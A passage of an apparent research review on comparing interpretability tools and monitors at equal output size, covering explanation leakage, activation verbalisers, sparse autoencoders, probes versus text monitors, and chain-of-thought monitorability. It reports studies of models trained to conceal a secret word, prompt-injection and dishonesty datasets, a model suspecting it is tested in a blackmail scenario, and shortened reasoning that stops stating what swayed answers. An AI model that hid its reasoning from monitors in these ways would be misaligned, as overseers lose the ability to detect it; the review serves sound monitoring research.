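Hase and colleagues found something similar on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They used a language model called T5 as the reader. During training they randomly left out the input or the explanation, so that one reader could make all three kinds of prediction. One of the models under study chose an answer and then wrote an explanation for it. With those explanations, the reader predicted 92.3 per cent of the model's answers, the highest for any source of explanations, but the explanations had a LAS of −1.3, not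 distinguishable from zero. Explanations written by people gave a slightly lower accuracy of 90.1 per cent but a LAS of 14.7.

The equal weighting makes the score less reliable when almost every explanation leaks. On SNLI, T5 could predict the answer from the explanation alone for about 97 per cent of the human explanations. Each explanation in the remaining 3 per cent counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one, so a few unusual cases can shift the overall score. This may be why the best model's LAS of 6.7 on SNLI had a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 4.5 points.

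Hase and colleagues checked the automated reader, T5, by judging 600 cases themselves. Their judgements of which explanations leaked agreed fairly well with T5's (a correlation of 0.53), but agreement was weaker on whether an explanation helped in a given case (0.29). Most disagreements about leakage were cases where T5 missed a leak that a person noticed, so a weak reader can make explanations look less leaky than they are.

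LAS has no term for length, so researchers who want to control for both leakage and length have to match lengths within each group.

### Readers that solve the task themselves

Poché and colleagues tested how well a reader can predict another model's labels for texts, such as film reviews or short biographies, when it knows nothing about that model, as in the input-only baseline. The target model labels half of the test texts wrongly, so a reader that always gives the correct label would score 50 per cent.

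Some readers saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no examples of the target's behaviour and no explanations. They still scored above 70 per cent on several datasets. To reach 70 per cent, a reader has to match at least 40 per cent of the target's errors. Presumably, many of the texts that mislead the target also mislead other language models.

Explanations changed little because so much was already available from prior knowledge. Poché and colleagues tried attributions, written rationales and concepts (descriptions of features inside the target model, such as those an SAE finds). For three of the four readers, concepts added about one to three points on average, and attributions and rationales added less or nothing. The fourth reader, Llama-3.1-8B, generally did worse with explanations. Across all readers, any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction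 in 77 to 90 per cent of cases on average.

The film reviews give the clearest evidence that the readers were judging sentiment themselves instead of predicting the target's answers. Given only the task and class names, every reader named the true sentiment more than 90 per cent of the time, and so matched the target in only about half of the cases. Explicitly telling one of the readers to reproduce another classifier's output, even when it disagreed, did not solve the problem and lowered the score in most versions of the test.

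Readers could score the same even when two methods gave them very different content. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, an SAE's leading concept for "dentist" included dentistry and teeth. Another method's leading concept, listed as evidence against the label, was about professors and scholarship. Readers averaged 71.2 per cent with either method.

This weakens any conclusion about length from such a test. If a reader makes nearly the same predictions whatever the explanation contains, a long and a short version will score about the same, even if one describes the target much better. Poché and colleagues still found gains from explanations, most clearly for emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the readers' own knowledge was less help.

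One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0". The reader must then learn what the labels mean from examples or explanations, so it can no longer rely on knowing the task. To test this remedy, Poché and colleagues added a baseline whose only concepts are the class names. For example, it might link Class_0 to the concept "surgeon" without giving any information about how the target recognises a surgeon.

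When the class names were hidden, this baseline beat every real concept method. It scored 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 points above the SAE, the best real method. The SAE therefore gained about 11.6 points, less than a reader can gain just from learning what the labels stand for. When the class names were visible, the baseline added only 0.2 points, and no two methods differed by more than about two points.

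A strict word limit would not have exposed the problem. The baseline needs only one name per class, so it is about as short as an explanation can be and would win by even more on gain per word. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline, testing several readers, choosing tasks unfamiliar to the readers and using more cases in which the target is wrong. Their readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A stronger reader might make better use of an explanation, but it might also predict more accurately without one.

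### Shuffled explanations

Shuffling explanations between cases changes their relevance while keeping the total amount of text roughly constant. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used this control in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt. The researchers gave four models six examples of each task, with or without explanations of the answers, and measured how well each model then did the task itself. Their results therefore concern how useful explanations are to the model reading them, not how well that model can predict another model's answers.

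Extra text raised accuracy on some tasks and lowered it on others. On a sarcasm detection task, explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini raised average accuracy from 58.7 to 81.4 per cent. On e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations, o3-mini's explanations lowered average accuracy from 72.4 to 60.8 per cent, while the human explanations left it almost unchanged at 72.6 per cent.

The researchers then paired each example with an explanation from a different example in the same task. Compared with matching explanations, this lowered average accuracy by 10.2 points for explanations written by GPT-4o-mini, 6.4 for those by o3-mini and 3.8 for those the models had written themselves. The researchers had used a faithfulness score to select the examples that supplied the matching explanations, so part of the difference may be due to the choice of examples. Still, the drop suggests that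 much of the benefit depends on the information each explanation contains about its example, not only on the length of the prompt.

In the sarcasm task, however, most of the gain remained when the explanations were shuffled. Average accuracy was 81.6 per cent with matching explanations from o3-mini, about 75.5 per cent with shuffled ones and 58.7 per cent with none. When Dhaini and colleagues gave the models no examples but told them to reason step by step, accuracy was 75.2 per cent, almost the same as with shuffled explanations. The prompts with explanations also asked the models to write their own, so the remaining gain may come from writing out some reasoning before answering. Matching only the text in the prompt would not control for this, because the model given explanations also writes more.

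## Sparse features, probes and activation descriptions at a fixed output size

Users can usually set the size of a white-box tool's output. They can cap a verbaliser at 150 tokens, train an SAE to use 64 features at a time, or train a probe to return a single score. This makes it easy to compare the tools at equal length, but it leaves other resources unequal. A verbaliser may have learned in training the answer it seems to get from an activation. An SAE can draw its 64 features from a small dictionary or a huge one. A language model that reads a whole conversation and returns one score may use a million times as much compute as a probe that also returns one score.

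### How verbalisers put activations into words

A language model first turns each token of its input into a list of numbers. Most verbalisers use this step to feed an activation from the model under study (the target) into a second model. The user writes a prompt with a placeholder token, puts the activation in the placeholder's position, and lets the second model continue the text.

Patchscopes needs no training if the second model is a copy of the target. The user takes the target's activation at one token and inserts it into the copy while the copy processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) instead trains the second model to answer questions about activations, and gives it the activations of every input token at one layer.

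The natural language autoencoder takes no question, so its developers needed another way to begin training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise the information a language model would need to predict the next words. They then trained one copy of the target model to write each summary from the matching activation, and another to recover the activation from the summary. After this stage, the rebuilt activations typically captured 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the originals. Joint training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent. In early runs without the summaries, the generated text sometimes became gibberish even as the reconstruction improved.

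The two copies could therefore develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes barely reduced the quality of reconstruction, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. Cutting each description to two or three sentences reduced the quality substantially, so a length limit does remove information about the activation, although an auditor may not need what is lost.

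### Answering from the input text alone

Suppose a verbaliser applied to the bank's loan model outputs "a new job and heavy borrowing". The auditor already has both facts from the application form, so the output is useful only if it reveals something about how the model treats them. In the theory section's notation, the form is part of K, the reader's existing knowledge, and the verbaliser should get credit only for what it adds to K.

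*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether earlier evaluations meet this standard. Each question has a subject, a relation and an answer, such as the United States, its currency and the dollar. The target processes a text that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser receives the target's activations and a question about the currency. In the baseline, the same kind of model receives the text and the question but no activations. Each output has at most 20 tokens and counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in it.

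| Method | Material from the target | Outputs per question | Average score, Llama 3 | Average score, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations of all input tokens at one layer | 1 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation of one token | One for each layer of the verbaliser | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text-only baseline | None | 1 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither verbaliser beat a model that had read only the text, so these questions can't show that a verbaliser reveals anything about the target beyond its input.

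The scoring favours Patchscopes, though. Patchscopes inserts the activation at each layer of the verbaliser in turn, which gives 32 outputs for the Llama model, and a question counts as correctly answered if any of them contains the answer. LIT and the text-only baseline get one attempt each. Patchscopes still came last, so the extra attempts did not make it wrongly appear to be the best method. They make a larger difference when Li and colleagues compare Patchscopes with a method that first recovers the input text.

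That comparison is called an inversion test. The researchers trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the activations that the text had produced. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary language model that did not see the activations. If this model does as well as a verbaliser, the verbaliser could succeed by recovering the input text from the activations and answering from general knowledge.

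Answering from the reconstructed text averaged 0.64 with the activations of all tokens at layer 15, against 0.61 for LIT at the same layer. LIT scored higher on both questions about athletes in Li and colleagues' table, although they write that inversion always wins in this setting. With only one token's activation, the better of their two inversion models averaged about 0.3, which is below the 0.38 for Patchscopes with its many outputs but above the 0.1 for Patchscopes with a single output. Whether inversion or Patchscopes looks better therefore depends on how many outputs Patchscopes is allowed, although part of its fall from 0.38 to 0.1 may come from the particular layers used in the single-output version.

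The inversion test shows only that a verbaliser could answer this way. To test whether a verbaliser reports the target's knowledge or its own, Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as a home country and a favourite food, then trained the target, but not the verbaliser, on their biographies. When the attributes fitted stereotypes associated with the names, LIT gave the right country 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, this fell to 3 per cent. With made-up names and attributes, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes, even though the target had learned them.

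Patchscopes did better on a few of the shuffled attributes, including favourite board game, where it scored 27 per cent and LIT scored 1 per cent. The researchers suspect that it benefited from having many chances to name one of a small set of games. If each of 32 outputs independently had a 1 per cent chance of containing the right game, at least one would contain it 28 per cent of the time. Real outputs are not independent, but the extra chances could explain a gap of this size even if both tools read the same information from the activation.

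The researchers then trained the verbaliser itself on made-up people. It named their attributes correctly an average of 35 per cent of the time with Patchscopes and 24 per cent with LIT. When they applied it to a target that had never learned about these people, the averages were 37 and 27 per cent. A faithful verbaliser would have had nothing to report, so the answers must have come from the verbaliser's own training or from guesses.

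Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their tests of natural language autoencoders. They expect that a language model with the full input would score highly on all the tests, so they use them only to compare autoencoders with each other. They also found that descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word. A description can't copy the whole text, because it has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer. The length limit therefore also pressures the verbaliser to do something other than repeat the text.

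### Choosing which positions to explain

A model produces a new activation at every token, so the output of an autoencoder grows with the number of positions the auditor explains. At 500 tokens per description, explaining every position in a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain much longer transcripts in full. When they looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, they explained 50 random positions in each transcript. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, this method found less suspicion than the model openly expressed in its reasoning. This was apparently because the model expressed its suspicion in a short passage that contained few of the 50 positions.

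In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied better ways to choose which positions to explain. They generated 4.7 million descriptions, averaging about 130 tokens each, with autoencoders for four open models. They defined the explanation budget as the number of positions in a transcript that an auditor can have explained, and tested budgets of one position, eight positions, and 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the transcript.

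The transcripts come from four datasets, each with its own threat. OpenPromptInjection contains inputs with planted instructions meant to replace the model's task. Tensor Trust contains attacks on a model guarding an access code, and Liars' Bench contains honest and dishonest answers. The fourth dataset uses models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Another language model read each description separately and judged whether it was about the threat. An audit succeeds if at least one of the chosen positions has a description judged to be about the threat.

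The researchers compared two ways to rank positions before generating any descriptions. One uses 13 signals from the target model's calculations, such as how unexpected a token was, where the model's attention went and how large the activation was. The other uses only the structure of the chat, so it doesn't require running the model. It records whether a token belongs to the user's message, the reply or the formatting between them, and its position in the sequence.

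Chat structure had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations of dataset and model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant position ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Combining pairs of signals helped, but the pairs still did worse than chat structure. In the ten combinations where relevant descriptions were rare, 49 per cent of the eight positions chosen using chat structure had relevant descriptions, against 39 per cent for the best pair of signals and 19 per cent for random choice.

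On three of the four datasets, chat structure with a budget of 5 per cent retained at least 95.8 per cent of the success rate achieved by explaining every position. The table shows these three datasets, with the success rate from explaining every position set to 100.

| Dataset | Random positions | Chat structure | Chat structure, when success requires three relevant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
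| OpenPromptInjection | 76.1 | 99.5 | 78.5 |
| Secret-word models | 59.4 | 95.8 | 56.8 |
| Tensor Trust | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Tensor Trust provides little evidence about the ranker, because random choice does equally well there. Between 68 and 86 per cent of all its positions have relevant descriptions, partly because descriptions of a model simply guarding its code also count as relevant. On Liars' Bench, where the evidence is spread over the whole conversation, chat structure retained only 81.3 per cent.

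The last column matters because individual descriptions are unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several positions, so they advise looking for repetition. An auditor who follows this advice needs more than one relevant description, and under that requirement a 5 per cent budget retains little more than half of the success rate for the secret-word models.

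Median transcript lengths in the four datasets run from 74 to 264 positions. A 5 per cent budget therefore means about 4 to 13 descriptions, or 500 to 1,700 tokens for the auditor to read, compared with 10,000 to 34,000 for a full set. These totals leave out the ranker's training data, which consisted of judged descriptions of every position in four fifths of the transcripts. The ranker was tested on the remaining fifth. An auditor who faces a new kind of threat would first need a set of labelled descriptions. The ranker also benefits from datasets that put the threat in a predictable part of the conversation, which a real attacker need not do.

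#### Evidence that the descriptions go beyond the text

The secret-word models also provide the best evidence against text inversion. Torrielli and colleagues trained three versions of each base model, each to conceal a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), and gave them the same prompts, which contained none of these words. At positions where the text was identical, descriptions named the model's own secret word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another version's word at most 2.8 per cent of the time. A tool that only reconstructed the input would have given the same answer for all three versions.

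The verbaliser's knowledge can't explain this difference either, because the researchers used one unchanged verbaliser for all three versions of a base model, and it had no exposure to their additional training. The descriptions must therefore reflect something in the activations that the input text does not supply.

This result limits what we can conclude from Li and colleagues, who tested older methods and mostly asked about facts. But the two studies are compatible, because a verbaliser may be able to report which familiar concept is active in a model and still fail to report a fact that only the model has learned. Any verbaliser knows the word "moon", but the made-up names and attributes were unfamiliar to Li and colleagues' verbalisers. The secret-word design is useful for comparing tools because it changes only the target and keeps the text, verbaliser and output length constant.

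### Equal numbers of active features

Researchers usually compare SAEs at the same number of active features per token. In the common TopK design, the developer sets this number in advance, and the SAE keeps only that many of the strongest features. An SAE that is allowed more features almost always reconstructs the activation more accurately, so without a common limit the less restricted SAE would tend to score better. The limit also keeps explanations short enough to use. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out that an explanation with a thousand terms would be unusable even if each term had a clear meaning.

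The usual score for an SAE at a fixed number of active features is the share of the activations' variance that it reproduces. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this score can hide large errors. In some models, a few extremely large values make the activations vary almost entirely along one direction. An SAE that reproduces that direction well gets a near-perfect score whatever else it misses. Their SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B, with 64 active features, reproduced 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

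They then trained a second SAE without the dominant direction and added that direction back afterwards. With 64 active features again, the error on everything else fell by 33.9 per cent for Qwen and by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent for the other models. The second version also passes on one number per activation that the count of 64 doesn't include, the amount along the dominant direction. One extra number is unlikely to explain a reduction of a third. More likely, the original SAE was using some of its 64 features on the dominant direction.

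Even SAEs with identical settings can give a reader different material. Delisle and Tan trained several on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting points. Of the 50 features with the largest effect on the model's predictions in one SAE, about 47 had no close match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Retraining an SAE could therefore give an auditor an almost entirely different list of the 50 most important features, even with the signal size unchanged.

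Better reconstruction at an equal feature count does not guarantee a more useful tool. SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark for sparse autoencoders, also tests whether features detect known concepts, keep separate concepts apart and have descriptions that predict when they are active. According to Delisle and Tan, its developers found that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably improve results on these other tests.

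**Dictionary size.** Two SAEs can both have 64 active features but draw them from dictionaries of very different sizes. There are about 2⁴⁷¹ ways to choose 64 features from a dictionary of 4,096 and about 2⁷²⁸ ways to choose them from 65,536. The choice of active features can therefore convey up to about 728 bits in the larger SAE, over 50% more than the 471 bits in the smaller one. The larger SAE's features can also be more specific, such as "recently started employment" where the smaller dictionary has only "employment".

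*Beyond Top Words* (2026), which uses SAE features to identify topics in collections of documents, found features easiest to interpret when few or a moderate number were active per document. It recommends starting with four or eight active features and a moderately large dictionary. Whether a larger dictionary was worthwhile depended on the collection and on the number of active features, so matching SAEs on dictionary size alone, or on the number of active features alone, could favour one SAE over another.

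Counting features also treats strong and weak features alike. Zhang and Wang examined more than 600 SAEs and found that, in the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input. In an extreme case, a single feature supplied about 60 per cent. Activation tended to be more concentrated in SAEs with fewer active features. If a reader is given descriptions of 64 features, only a few of them might therefore matter much.

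### Longer descriptions of the same features

In Pando and AuditBench, the investigating model read descriptions of features, so the amount of text depended on the number of features and the length of each description. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives 10 to 20 tokens as the typical length of a description. Researchers test a description by having a model predict, from the description alone, where the feature will be active in new text.

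At 10 to 20 tokens per feature, describing all 64 active features at one position would take 640 to 1,280 tokens. The autoencoders in Torrielli and colleagues' study describe a position in about 130 tokens, which would be enough to describe only 6 to 13 SAE features. To match the two tools on output length, an experimenter would have to choose which features to drop, and the result would depend on that choice as much as on the SAE.

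Zhang and Wang tested whether longer descriptions change the results of an SAE evaluation. They mainly found that the features which supply the most activation are harder to interpret than the rest. But these features may just be more complicated and need more than the 15 words the researchers had asked for. To check this, they asked a language model to describe 2,240 features from 28 SAEs in 15, 30 or 60 words. A judge then used only the description to rank three texts by how strongly each would activate the feature. Random guessing would get the full order right one time in six.

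| Requested length | Actual average length | Correct rankings | Gap between the strongest quarter of features and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 words | 23.0 words | 57.3% | −4.5 points |
| 30 words | 29.3 words | 58.9% | −4.1 points |
| 60 words | 35.5 words | 60.2% | −4.8 points |

The extra words raised accuracy by 2.9 points, but the strongest features gained no more than the others, and the gap stayed about the same. A shortage of words therefore does not seem to explain why the strongest features are harder to interpret.

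The descriptions varied less in length than requested: the requested length quadrupled, but the actual length grew by only 54 per cent. The shortest descriptions were about one and a half times the requested length, and the longest were little more than half the length allowed. The test therefore gives good evidence about descriptions of 23 to 35 words, but none about descriptions of 10 or 100 words. Future comparisons should report the number of words the reader received, because the requested length is a poor measure of signal size.

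Changing the writer or the judge had a much larger effect than changing the length. On a separate set of six SAEs, Zhang and Wang tried Mistral-7B and GPT-5.6 Sol in every combination of writer and judge. The strongest features were harder to interpret on average in every combination, but the gap ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points, while it varied by less than one point across the three lengths. A researcher who matched descriptions on length but gave one tool a better writer would have controlled the smaller source of variation.

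### One score against a full reading

A reader may need very few features to answer a single yes-or-no question. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) built detectors that combine a few SAE features with simple logic, such as "this feature and not that one". Across 24 tasks, the detectors used an average of 3.8 features and reached 80.5 per cent accuracy. Probes that could use all of the roughly 16,000 features in the dictionary were only 1.2 points more accurate. The small detectors are far easier to read, but finding the right features for each task still requires labelled examples and the full dictionary.

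An ordinary probe reduces the signal further, to one score. The main alternative to a probe for monitoring a deployed model is a text monitor, a language model that reads the conversation and judges it. A text monitor can also return one score, so the two may have the same output size. Researchers therefore tend to compare them by accuracy and by how much compute they use.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They compared the probes with text monitors built from models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The probes did about as well as the mid-sized monitors while using roughly a millionth of the compute. The largest monitors had the best overall accuracy. The gap was clearest when each method could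 wrongly flag only 1 per cent of harmless conversations. At that limit, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55 per cent.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) gives formulas for the compute used by probes and text monitors, which show how the two can differ by a factor of a million. For a conversation of L tokens and activations of H numbers each, a probe that averages over the tokens takes about LH + 2H operations. A text monitor with P parameters takes about 2PL. With 1,000 tokens, 5,000 numbers per activation and an 8-billion-parameter monitor, the probe takes about 5 million operations and the monitor takes 16 trillion, about three million times as many.

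This calculation counts no compute for the activations, because the deployed model has to produce them anyway to write its reply. If the probe was trained on a different model, however, the conversation must also pass through that second model to produce activations. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this takes about 64 trillion operations in the example above, four times as many as the text monitor. *When Do Model Internals Help?* tested probes in this way on replies from two smaller models, and text monitors were generally more accurate once the full reply was available. The probes had no compute advantage in that comparison, and their input was no smaller than the text monitors' input. For one of the smaller models, it also included hidden reasoning that the text monitors did not see.

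The cost of a text monitor also depends on how it reads a conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) measures this cost as the total price of the tokens a monitor reads and writes. In a conversation of 20 messages with 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads 10,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads 105,000. Both return a score after each message, so their output doesn't show the difference. The benchmark therefore plots how much misuse each monitor detects against its cost per conversation, which shows whether a cheaper monitor detects as much.

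#### Matching probes and monitors on cost

Because a probe takes less compute than a text monitor, a developer with a fixed computing budget can run a probe on everything and still run a text monitor on some cases. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with the most uncertain probe scores to a text monitor and averaged the two scores. For the same amount of compute, this generally did better than either tool alone. It helped even when the text monitor was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

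Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found much the same with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed comparably to text monitors based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining a probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The results informed Google's decision to use such probes in Gemini.

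Their work also shows that a probe's performance can depend heavily on how it produces its single score. A simple probe scores every token and takes the average. If a harmful request takes up 50 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt, it gets only half a per cent of the weight in that average, so the other tokens can mask it. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or short passages instead, and these worked better on long prompts. Both kinds of probe output one number, so the improvement came entirely from what that number summarises.

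The labelled data used to train a probe also affects the comparison. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly. With enough of these examples, the probe outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor, which had received none. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test conversations, so the probe could learn from examples how GPT-4o labelled high-stakes conversations, while a prompted monitor had to infer this from a description. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) likewise reports a preliminary test in which probes outperformed much larger language models that were given only a prompt.

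Text monitors can use labelled data too. McKenzie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter text monitor on the same synthetic conversations as the probe, and it was among the best methods overall. To find out how much of a probe's success comes from access to activations, an experimenter should give the text monitor the same labelled examples, through training or in its prompt, and report how much compute each one uses.

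## Chain-of-thought excerpts: how much of the reasoning a monitor reads

If the developer gives a text monitor access to the chain of thought, the monitor can read the final output, the reasoning or both, usually along with the prompt. These options differ in length as well as in kind. The maths solutions in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) averaged 4,208 tokens, while the answer to such a problem often takes fewer than ten. A monitor that does better with the reasoning may therefore do so only because it read more text.

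### One extra line can matter more than the reasoning

The length of a reasoning excerpt is a poor guide to how much it helps a monitor. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) kept the reasoning the same and varied what else the monitor was given. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions and had eight language models judge whether each solution contained an error. Given only the problem and the solution, the models averaged 63.7 per cent balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed. Adding the correct final answer raised the average to 79.6 per cent.

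The added answer is short, but it lets a monitor find errors by comparing it with the solution's final answer. On solutions with a wrong final answer, the share flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. On another 24 solutions, which reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points (95 per cent interval −19.6 to +3.0), so there was no sign that the monitors had also become better at checking reasoning.

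A rule that flags a solution only if its final answer is wrong, regardless of the reasoning, would score 88.8 per cent on this test. That is higher than the average score of monitors given the full solution and the correct answer. The rule scores so well because 83 of the 107 faulty solutions have a wrong final answer, though it would miss all 24 of the harder cases, where the reasoning is faulty but the final answer is correct. A comparison between reading outputs and reading reasoning therefore depends heavily on how often faulty reasoning leads to a result that looks wrong.

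The extra line can also make monitors miss errors. Yeadon and colleagues told seven of the monitors that a solution's own wrong answer was correct. The share of faulty solutions they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a monitor had located the exact false step without help, it passed the solution when given the false answer.

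### Tests of monitorability

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests that several later studies reuse. Its main result, as summarised in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), is that most current frontier models are fairly easy to monitor, but not perfectly so. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) ran six of the tests on twelve models. Its monitor read the reasoning and some context about the task, but not the final answer. The tests are of three types.

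| Type | Example | What the monitor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The prompt hints at an answer | Tell whether the hint influenced the model |
| Process | A physics question with known solution paths, each a set of theorems | Identify the theorems the model used |
| Outcome property | A question about a chart, with the image removed | Predict whether the model will answer misleadingly or admit that the image is missing |

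Intervention and outcome tests penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. The process test has no such penalty and counts the correct responses in which the monitor finds every theorem of at least one solution path. A long chain of thought that tries many theorems has more chances to include a complete path, so the scoring rule alone could produce a link between length and this score.

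Some of the tests also leave little room for extra text to help. Van Deventer and colleagues found that most models scored near the maximum on the physics questions and near the minimum on a test with suggested moral judgements. Doubling the length of the excerpts on either test might not change the scores, whatever the added text contained.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use Gemini 2.5 Pro to score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that someone with the user's expertise would need to reach the same output. Emmons and colleagues score only responses that correctly answer difficult questions, because on easy ones the model may not need the reasoning it writes. Across five models,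 average legibility ranged from 97.3 to 99.9 per cent of the maximum and average coverage from 95.3 to 99.4 per cent.

These scores describe the text, not how much a monitor gains by reading it, but they are still useful for studying excerpts. When Emmons and colleagues deleted random paragraphs or the most important step, coverage fell, but the remaining text often stayed legible. A reader of an excerpt may therefore have no sign that anything is missing. Neither score penalises length, so a very long chain of thought can get full marks even if a monitor with a limited reading budget would never reach the important part.

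### Why longer reasoning may only look easier to monitor

*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that monitoring generally became easier as an agent's record of its work grew longer. Long reasoning tends to come with harder tasks and more computation, so this correlation doesn't show that a monitor benefits from reading more.

Suppose the bank's loan model decides an easy application in two sentences of reasoning and a borderline one in two pages. A monitor looking for breaches of lending policy may do better on the borderline case because the model had to work out its rule in writing. Two pages on the easy case would not help the monitor if the model never needed to reason through it.

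Sorting runs by length therefore also affects which questions fall into each group. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tracked how long models reasoned about graduate-level science questions. After 8,192 tokens, only 18.7 per cent of runs by Qwen3-14B and 9.1 per cent of runs by gpt-oss-20b were still going. A score based only on runs longer than that would describe an unusual minority of cases.

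Another approach is to train a model to reason more briefly and test it on the same questions. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this with three small open models in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. One training method cut off reasoning at a fixed length, another stated a target length in the prompt, and the third rewarded responses that were shorter than other attempts at the same problem. A monitor then read only the reasoning and judged whether something in the input had swayed the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the monitor catches real influence and raises few false alarms.

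The effect of shortening depended on the kind of influence. When the input revealed the user's own views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with reasoning up to 70 per cent shorter. A model can state in one sentence that the user's opinion mattered, and even the shortest reasoning often opened with such a sentence. The medical questions included an added sentence that favoured a wrong answer, such as a claim that most colleagues believed it. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less on these questions, but all three models trained to the tightest target, 512 tokens, lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

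Missing text explains only part of that loss. With the tightest target, Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the added sentence. The monitor judged that the model had ignored it in 40 per cent of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6 per cent. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the suggestion but presented it as confirming a medical argument. The share of such responses that did this rose from 11 to 37 per cent. In those cases the monitor could read the relevant words, but the model no longer gave them as its reason.

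Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the score tracked how much training had shortened a model's reasoning rather than the reasoning's length. Under the tightest target, Olmo3-7B wrote more than a version of Qwen3-8B trained with the fixed cut-off, yet scored 0.49 to Qwen's 0.83. This is good evidence against a simple rule that more tokens make monitoring easier. It is weaker evidence about the effect of shortening itself, because the two models differ in other ways and heavy shortening may go with larger changes to the model. In a parallel test of how well readers predicted the models' answers, most of the decline came from models answering less consistently, which no explanation could have fixed.

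Earlier results also conflict. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitoring, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty made monitoring harder in toy tasks.

### Designs that separate length from its companions

To find out how extra text affects a monitor, an experimenter has to change the text it reads while keeping the model's run the same. The table compares the designs above with three more tightly controlled ones.

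| Design | Stays the same | Changes | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort runs by length | Model | Task difficulty, computation, text disclosed | Three possible causes at once |
| Train for brevity | Tasks | Model, computation, text disclosed | Training may change behaviour too |
| Truncate a finished chain of thought | Task, run and output | Text disclosed | Early and late parts differ in content |
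| Take excerpts of equal length | Task, run, output and length | Part disclosed | The choice of excerpt can add information |
| Stop two runs at the same token | Task and token limit | Prompt or effort setting | One run may have finished |

In a truncation test, the experimenter saves a finished chain of thought and gives the monitor its first 500 tokens, then its first 1,000, and so on. The model has already finished running, so any change in the monitor's accuracy comes from what the monitor read. But the last part of a chain of thought often states the conclusion, so it can matter far more than its length suggests. Repeating the test with text cut from the beginning instead would show whether the monitor needs more of the reasoning or only the final lines.

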